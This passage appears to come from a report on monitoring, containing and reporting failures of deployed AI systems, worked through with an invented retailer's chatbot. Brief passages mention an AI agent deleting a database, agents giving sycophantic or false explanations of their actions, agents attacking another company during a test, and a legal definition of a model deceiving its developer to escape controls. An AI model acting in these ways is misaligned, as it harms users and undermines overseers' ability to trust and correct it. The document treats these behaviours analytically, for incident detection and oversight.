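| Repairs | Improvised fixes 22.4%, recovery without intervention 19.7%, rollback 15.2%, configuration 13.0%, infrastructure 12.1%, action by customers or partners 10.0%, code 7.6% |

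Invalid output includes poor answers and errors by content filters. The service returned these results without reporting an error, so ordinary service measures would show nothing wrong. A faulty processor sometimes produced gibberish, and an engineer who recorded only the model version would have trouble tracing it to the hardware.

Code bugs caused about a fifth of the incidents, but engineers changed code in only 7.6%. They usually had a faster way to restore the service, such as rolling back to an earlier version.

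The data are old for this field and come from one company, Microsoft, which also employed many of the researchers. They also reflect a cloud provider's view: Microsoft would probably never open an incident if the retailer's assistant gave the wrong return period, so the 14.5% figure greatly understates how often users get false answers.

Automatic detection did better in a newer study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which examined 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Automatic systems raised the alert before any customer did in about 74% of them. We can't conclude that monitoring improved, because the study covers only serious incidents in one serving system. About 60% of the incidents were failures of the software that runs the models, often timeouts, which monitors detect easily. Only about five involved invalid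 output from a wrong configuration, so we can infer little from the 74% about how soon a monitor would notice a false answer.

### What practitioners say is missing

For their 2026 report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, the largest with 157 people, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure gives a steady service
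- human factors: how people and the system affect each other
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people

Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods, and some didn't know what to measure. Correct answers were often not available to check outputs against. Logs were hard to assemble when a system ran across many machines.

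Information also fails to reach the people who need it. A model's developer may not know how a deployer's customers use it, and the deployer can't inspect the model's internals. Trade secrets and privacy law limit what developers and deployers can share, and neither group gains much from publicising its failures. One participant was still unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw.

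The report records experts' views and doesn't test any method, so the retailer can't use it to decide which monitor to buy. Human factors got more attention in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject, but it may also reflect who came to the workshops.

### What a clean audit means

A random audit can supply some of the missing correct answers. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of the retailer's conversations and find no failures. If p is the true failure rate and n the number checked, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

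(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, that allows up to about ten failures a day.

The same formula gives how large an audit must be to find a rare failure. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, reviewers must check about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Each conversation takes $1.50 of staff time to check, so checking 3,000 costs $4,500 and checking 30,000 costs $45,000. Missed reports of dangerous products occur once in 100,000 conversations, so the retailer would have to check a whole month of conversations to find one, at a cost of $450,000. The reports that staff wrote for the release tests are a better check.

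These figures hold only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every failure. If reviewers miss half the failures, the upper bound from the clean audit doubles to 0.2%. The retailer can estimate how many they miss by adding conversations with known errors to the sample, without telling the reviewers which ones.

### Looking where failures are likely

Reviewers find more failures if they concentrate on suspicious conversations, such as those where the customer repeated a question or asked to speak to a person. But the team then has to weight the results to estimate how often failures occur across all conversations.

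Suppose 5% of a week's 70,000 conversations are suspicious, and reviewers check a random 500 of those and a random 500 of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Checked | False answers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3,500 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Ordinary | 66,500 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

The reviewers found 31 false answers in 1,000 conversations, but 3.1% is not the failure rate, because half the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of conversations. Weighting each group by its real size gives

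0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.49%

A purely random audit of 1,000 would have found about five false answers, so the targeted audit gave engineers about six times as many examples to learn from. However, its estimate of the overall rate is less precise. The single error found among the ordinary conversations counts as 133 errors in that estimate, so finding one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

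Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence it reported and simulated audits of 200 answers. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when they sampled equally from each group, and by 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, because people still check a sample from every group.

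The retailer should therefore use a proportional sample to estimate its failure rate and a separate, targeted one to find failures to repair.

### Language models as judges

A language model could check all 10,000 conversations a day, but its errors would distort the count. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the share of answers a judge model passes equals the true share of right answers only if the judge is perfect. For example, a judge that passed every answer would score any assistant at 100% accuracy.

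Let a be the true share of right answers, s the chance that the judge passes a right answer, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. Then

share passed = s × a + f × (1 − a)

a = (share passed − f) / (s − f)

People have to check some answers to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use those checks to correct the raw score.

Suppose 98% of the assistant's answers are right, and the judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge then passes 93.7% of all answers, so the raw score implies an error rate of 6.3%, about three times the true rate of 2%. The formula recovers the true rate only if the team has an accurate value for s, the judge's pass rate for right answers. If the team estimated s at 96%, it would calculate an error rate of 3.5%, and if it estimated 94%, it would calculate 0.5%.

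To estimate s to within one point, people would need to check about 1,800 right answers. In this example, checking 1,800 random answers without using the judge would give the error rate to within about 0.6 points, which is more precise than the corrected score.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on a text benchmark, which gave 56 pairings. Even with the cost of running the judge left out, only six pairings required fewer human checks than a direct audit of the same precision. On a benchmark with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgments of GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as a direct audit. A judge can score well by approving nearly every answer when most answers are right.

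The judges in these tests were given only the question, the options and the chosen answer. The retailer's judge could also be given the returns policy, which should help, although free-form answers are harder to mark than multiple choice. The judge's error rates may change when customers start asking about something new, so people would have to keep checking them.

A judge with the error rates above would still be useful for choosing which answers people review. About 22% of the answers it rejected would be wrong, compared with 2% of a random sample. Reviewers would also need to check some of the answers it passed, because it would pass 30% of the wrong answers.

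### Setting alarms by cost

If most alarms are false, people respond more slowly or stop responding. This alarm fatigue helps explain why the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. Chen and colleagues note that false alarms also take engineers away from real incidents. One Microsoft monitor raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. A lower percentage or a shorter period would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

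The retailer can choose a limit by comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of undetected faults. Suppose its harness looks up 400 orders an hour, of which eight normally fail. About once every 30 days, a fault raises the average to 20 failures an hour. Each false alarm costs $60 of an engineer's time. The table gives the total cost over 30 days if an undetected fault costs $200 an hour and if it costs $5,000 an hour.

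| Alarm at | False alarms in 30 days | Average hours to detect the fault | Total cost at $200 an hour | Total cost at $5,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failures | 46 | 1.0 | $2,960 | $7,960 |
| 16 failures | 6 | 1.2 | $590 | $6,280 |
| 20 failures | 0.2 | 1.9 | $390 | $9,450 |

The best of these limits is 20 for the cheaper fault and 16 for the expensive one, where waiting longer costs more than six wasted investigations. A limit of 13 is too low even for the expensive fault, and the table makes it look better than it is by assuming that engineers would still investigate promptly after 46 false alarms.

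Services that receive few requests need a different method. At ten requests an hour, a single failure exceeds a 4% limit. If the team raises the limit to avoid false alarms, the service could stop working without anyone noticing. Ranganathan and colleagues found that little-used services and loose limits delayed detection at Microsoft. The retailer could send such a service a test request with a known answer every few minutes and raise an alarm after two failures in a row.

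### Getting user reports to engineers

Customers sometimes notice a fault before any monitor detects it, as they did when Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. In Microsoft's AI services, reports from people were less often false alarms than reports from monitors, although support staff may have filtered out some mistaken reports first.

Incidents reported by people took longer to resolve, however. Microsoft had to pass 14.3% of them from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of the incidents that monitors found. A customer may write only that "the assistant is being stupid", while a monitor's report usually names the failing service and often links to repair instructions.

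The retailer can narrow this difference with a "report this answer" button that attaches the conversation number, which links the report to the versions and tool calls in the log. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most people would ignore the surveys and only unhappy people would reply.

Customer service may resolve a complaint without reporting the fault to an engineer. Suppose an employee apologises for an AI assistant's false answer about returns, gives the customer a $20 voucher and marks the case as resolved. The customer may be satisfied, but the assistant will give the same answer to the next person who asks. Customer service should label every complaint about the assistant and send copies to an engineer who has time set aside to read them.

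Complaints need to be pooled over several days because each day's number is small. If one in 25 customers who receive a false answer complains, the retailer's 50 false answers a day produce two complaints on average. A regression that doubled the errors would raise the average to four, but four or more complaints would also arrive on about one normal day in seven. Over a week, 28 complaints instead of the usual 14 would be very unlikely to be chance. Grouping complaints by topic and software version could reveal the problem sooner. Staff should act on a report of a dangerous product without waiting for similar reports.

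Customers also need a way to dispute what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. The documents may omit existing controls, so these counts don't establish how many products lack a way to challenge an action. A simple first step for the retailer is to put a reference number on every refund decision, so that a customer who disagrees can quote it and a person can find the record.

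## Containing, correcting and reporting a failure

Once someone notices a failure, the organisation has to limit the damage, often before it understands the cause. Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Monday, an employee of the invented retailer moves the returns page to a new web address. The assistant's search program can no longer find the page and retrieves an archived copy instead, which gives the old return period of 90 days rather than the current 30. The assistant misinforms 40 customers an hour. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, an engineer notices several similar complaints.

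### The order of work

1. Confirm the fault. The engineer asks the assistant about returns, gets "90 days", and finds the archived page in the log.
2. Rate its severity. Many customers are affected, but the retailer can repay any money they lose, so the decision goes to the head of customer service.
3. Limit exposure. The assistant stops explaining returns and links to the current policy page.
4. Preserve records. The engineer copies the logs, the archived page, the search index and the settings before anyone repairs them.
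5. Restore service. The team repairs the search, reruns its saved test cases and turns the explanations back on for 5% of customers.
6. Find the people affected.
7. Correct the harm.
8. Report the failure to anyone the law or a contract requires.
9. Investigate the cause.

The order can change with the danger. If the assistant may be telling people that a sparking kettle is safe, staff should take over those conversations before anyone has confirmed the fault, because a false alarm would take up a few hours of work and a real fault could injure someone. In the returns case, it is reasonable to copy the records first, since about seven more customers would get a wrong answer if copying took ten minutes. Reporting may also have to come earlier, since some legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

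### How many wrong answers a fault produces

The retailer needs two hours to contain the fault after detecting it. Its exposure is

false answers per hour × (hours to detect + hours to contain)

40 × (30 + 2) = 1,280

| Change | Calculation | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × (30 + 2) | 1,280 |
| Detection takes half as long | 40 × (15 + 2) | 680 |
| Containment takes half as long | 40 × (30 + 1) | 1,240 |

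Faster detection prevents 600 false answers, while faster containment prevents only 40. If each false answer costs $20, as assumed earlier, the retailer could spend up to $12,000 on halving its detection time and recover the money the first time such a fault occurred.

The advice reverses when a monitor catches a fault quickly but nobody on duty can act on it. Suppose an alarm sounds at night, six minutes after a fault begins, and it takes another two hours to reach a manager who is allowed to switch the function off. Exposure is 40 × (0.1 + 2) = 84. Halving detection time reduces it only to 82, while halving containment time reduces it to 44, so this retailer should let the night engineer switch the function off.

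### Choosing how to contain it

| Choice | When it helps | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A release caused the fault | Old faults return, and the old version may not read newer records |
| Disabling one function | The fault affects a single task | Customers lose that task, and other functions may depend on it |
| Narrowing access | The fault affects certain users, places or volumes of traffic | Remaining users are still exposed, and excluded users may need the service most |
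| Human takeover | The volume is small enough for staff | Queues grow, urgent messages wait and tired staff make mistakes |
| Full shutdown | Any use could injure someone, or nobody knows how far the fault extends | Everyone who relies on the service loses it at once |

Rolling back the language model would not fix the retailer's problem, because the model correctly repeated the page it received. Moving the returns page back might fix it, if the search program then finds that page again.

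The assistant handles about 417 conversations an hour, of which perhaps 60 are about returns. Shutting it down and having staff take over would prevent false answers that cost $800 an hour, but it would need 21 people at a time and cost $625 an hour. Passing only the returns questions to staff would need three people and cost $90 an hour. Linking to the policy page would need no staff, although some customers would misread the page or give up.

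This calculation assumes that the fault is confined to returns. If the engineer suspects that the search program has also lost pages on product safety, the retailer should restrict much more of the assistant and restore each topic after checking it. Shutting down a chatbot is only a nuisance, but shutting down other systems can be dangerous, since a fleet of stopped driverless cars can block a fire engine.

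### The Deployment Corrections framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed an early response plan for developers of the most capable AI models. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, but much of the plan also suits ordinary failures. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The developer can restrict five things:

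- who may use the model
- how often they may use it
- its capabilities or features, for example by filtering its output
- the purposes they may use it for
- its availability to anyone, by shutting it down

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer raises the number of requests users can make per hour, and people then use the model to run agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It also contacts safety-critical customers who weren't on the approved list to discuss other systems they could use.

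That exemption makes sense for misuse, where the danger comes from hostile users, but it would be a mistake for many malfunctions. For example, if the model has started giving wrong medical advice, an exempted ambulance service is the customer most at risk.

O'Brien and colleagues limit the plan to models that the developer still controls, such as those it offers through an API, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. They expect companies to hesitate to restrict a model, since doing so can damage their reputation, cost them money and expose them to legal claims while competitors keep selling. They recommend using contracts to agree restrictions with customers in advance. The retailer should want this too, because its provider might restrict the model suddenly. The contract should specify how the provider will warn the retailer, and the retailer needs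 a fallback that works without that provider.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign voluntarily, now has provisions similar to parts of the plan. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to decide before an incident who has authority to act. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties concern large-scale "systemic" risks, so they don't require anyone to appoint a person who can switch off a retailer's chatbot.

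Companies have used similar measures without necessarily following the framework. Apple switched off news summaries but left other summaries on, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions and then restored the previous version of the model. These cases are weak evidence that the paper influenced anyone, since software companies were disabling features and rolling back releases long before 2023.

### Finding and helping the people affected

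To find everyone who received the wrong return period, the retailer should search its logs for answers based on the archived page. Searching for "90 days" would miss an answer that said "three months" and include correct answers about a 90-day warranty. The 1,280 answers may have gone to fewer than 1,280 people, since some could have asked twice. The retailer can't email anyone who wasn't logged in, so it should also put a notice in the chat window and on the returns page.

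The retailer should first email the customers who have the least time left to act on a correction. A customer who bought a toaster on Monday has almost a month, but one who bought it 28 days earlier has two days.

The retailer should also honour the 90-day return period for everyone who was told they had it. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's false statement, and arguing with each customer would probably cost more than accepting a few late returns. If the assistant has told customers that a recalled kettle is safe, staff should phone them the same day, keep trying until they reach them, and record who has confirmed that they have stopped using it.

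False answers can also remain in the retailer's own records. The harness may have saved "customer has until March to return" in its stored memory for a conversation, and an employee may have copied it into the customer's file. The team should correct both records and keep the affected conversations out of any data it uses to train or test the assistant.

### Four questions about the cause

A root-cause investigation looks for the conditions that allowed a failure to happen and do harm. For the retailer, it could start with four questions.

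| Question | What the team finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the fault arise? | The search program accepted an archived page when the current one moved | Remove archived pages from the search |
| Why did it pass the tests? | The tests used saved copies of documents, and nobody treated moving a page as a release | Run the tests on the live search after every policy edit |
| Why did nobody see it for 30 hours? | Every request succeeded, and customer service settled complaints without telling engineers | Ask the live assistant about returns every hour and compare the answer with the policy |
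| Why did it do harm? | The assistant wrote the return period in its own words | Display wording that staff have approved |

Each repair needs an owner and a date. The last repair wouldn't have stopped the search program from failing, but it would have kept the wrong number from reaching customers. The hourly question would have cut the time to detect the failure from 30 hours to at most one.

If the team had recorded the cause as "the model hallucinated" and closed the case, it might have bought a better model, which would have given the same wrong answer from the archived page. The team can test whether the page is the cause by replaying 100 of the saved questions. It first runs them through the original model with the current page, then restores the archived page and tries a different model. If the first change fixes nearly every answer and the second fixes almost none, the page is the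 problem. If the original model still answers "90 days" when given the current page, the model is at fault, and the team still has to find out why the tests missed it.

An inquiry that settles on "human error" can stop just as early. The employee did move the page, but moving pages is ordinary work and nothing warned her that the assistant depended on the address. Retraining her would leave that dependency in place, and the next person could break it the same way. If Uber had done nothing after the Tempe crash except replace its inattentive operator, its software would still have discarded a pedestrian's movement history every time it changed the pedestrian's label.

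An employee who knowingly bypasses a safety check may deserve discipline, and a company that ignores warnings may deserve a fine, so people can reasonably object that this approach excuses everyone. But assigning responsibility is a separate decision, and punishing someone doesn't repair the search program. Investigators also can't trace causes forever. A sensible place to stop is a condition the organisation can change, or can persuade a supplier to change.

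### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

An agent that has deleted a database will usually explain its actions if someone asks, as the PocketOS agent did. That explanation is also generated text and may be wrong. The harness may have discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, as happened in Claude Code, and a model that tends to agree with users may accept whatever cause an angry user suggests.

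An investigator can test whether an agent's explanation for deleting data is reliable. She can give the same log to several fresh sessions and ask why the agent deleted the data, suggesting haste in one question and an ambiguous instruction in another. If the explanation changes to match the suggestion, it is weak evidence of the cause. She can also copy the log, add a deletion that never happened, and ask about it. An agent that apologises for the false deletion and explains its motives would probably respond the same way to a real one.

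The agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. If the agent writes that it found a token in a certain file, the investigator can check the tool log for that file access. The log is the evidence, and its value doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Who has to report what

The main reporting duties cover quite different events. In the EU's AI Act, *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, a federal order covers vehicle crashes, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain, and FDA rules cover medical devices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers developers of the largest models.

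| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrections | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
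| NHTSA's crash order | Manufacturers, and companies that operate automated vehicles | Certain crashes with automated driving or advanced driver assistance in use | NHTSA | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month for less serious crashes of automated vehicles |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
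| California's law | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the 15-day deadline. It may send an incomplete report first.

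Article 73 also says that, before telling the authorities, a provider may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This doesn't forbid stopping a dangerous system, since it covers only investigations, but an engineer who edits the live system to see what happens could violate the rule. Experimenting on a saved copy is safer.

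### When Article 73 applies

It is unclear when Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers reporting of serious incidents, starts to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so on paper that article has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same interpretation for AI in regulated products.

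But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those the EU postponed, so it isn't clear whose incidents must be reported in the meantime. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2027 and 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk rules and doesn't list them among the rules the Commission began to enforce in August 2026.

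Authorities will probably receive few Article 73 reports before December 2027. A provider whose system has contributed to a death would still be unwise to assume it needn't report, because the text doesn't postpone the duty and a court might apply it as written. Guidance from the Commission could settle the matter. It published a draft in September 2025, but the final version hadn't appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the amendments in summer 2026.

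Article 55 is clearer. It has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

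### The American rules

NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. A company has five days to report a crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. The same deadline applies to a crash that required a tow truck if the vehicle was driving itself.

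Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA within one day. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because companies had to keep staff available every weekend, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the worst crashes. The change seems reasonable, provided they keep doing so. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the new reporting rules for dropping some reports and doing too little about companies that underreport.

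Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices within ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer. This system is weaker for AI because somebody has to suspect the device. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, the death may look like a normal result of severe illness.

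California's threshold is much higher. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
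- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

### Failures that none of these rules cover

The retailer wouldn't have to report its 1,280 false answers, its double refunds or its outdated sales forecasts under any of these rules. Customer service and sales forecasting aren't high-risk uses, and the retailer doesn't develop frontier models, vehicles or medical devices. Other laws may apply in particular cases, such as product-safety law if a kettle is dangerous or privacy law if customer records leak. Since September 2026, the EU has also required manufacturers to report severe security incidents in digital products, but stating the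 wrong return period isn't one.

More serious failures can also fall outside the reporting rules. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone hasn't crashed, so NHTSA's order doesn't require a report, although the company did have to report the later recall. None of the three American rules would have covered the false gun alert in Baltimore County. Gradual drift fits such rules particularly poorly because there may be no single event to report.

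### Should more failures be reportable?

Failures should be reported more widely mainly because each company sees only its own. If three retailers use the same search program and each finds an archived page in its answers, each may treat it as a local mistake. A regulator with all three reports could warn everyone else. NHTSA uses crash reports to look for such patterns, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping those reports mandatory.

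*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) adds that some harms come from several systems interacting. Its example is fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement between sellers. The paper argues that the draft guidance for Article 73 assumes a single system and a single occurrence. The point about interaction is sound, and Article 73 itself already covers incidents that a system "indirectly" leads to. But higher fuel prices don't obviously belong to any of the Act's categories of serious harm, so better guidance alone might not make that example reportable.

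The main argument against requiring companies to report every failure is the time it would take. NHTSA estimates that its streamlined US crash-reporting order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The retailer's assistant gives about 50 false answers on a normal day, or 18,250 a year. At one hour per report, this one retailer would spend nearly as much time on reports as all the companies covered by NHTSA's order. The regulator would also struggle to find the serious cases among so many reports. NHTSA found that duplicate crash reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. Companies might also look less hard for faults if every discovery brought paperwork and legal risk.

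The objection is convincing against requiring a report for every wrong answer, but much weaker against requiring one for each underlying fault. The retailer would file a single report about the archived page, giving the cause, the number of people affected and the repair. A law could require such a report for any fault that injures someone, could easily have injured someone, or produces more than, say, 1,000 false answers before the company contains it.

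With that threshold of 1,000 false answers, the retailer would have to report its 1,280. If it had detected the fault in half the time, it would have given 680 and would not have had to report them, so the threshold gives companies a useful incentive to detect faults quickly. But a company that never checks its answers would not learn that it had passed the threshold. Wider reporting rules would therefore also need to require monitoring, or the most careless companies would appear to have the fewest failures.
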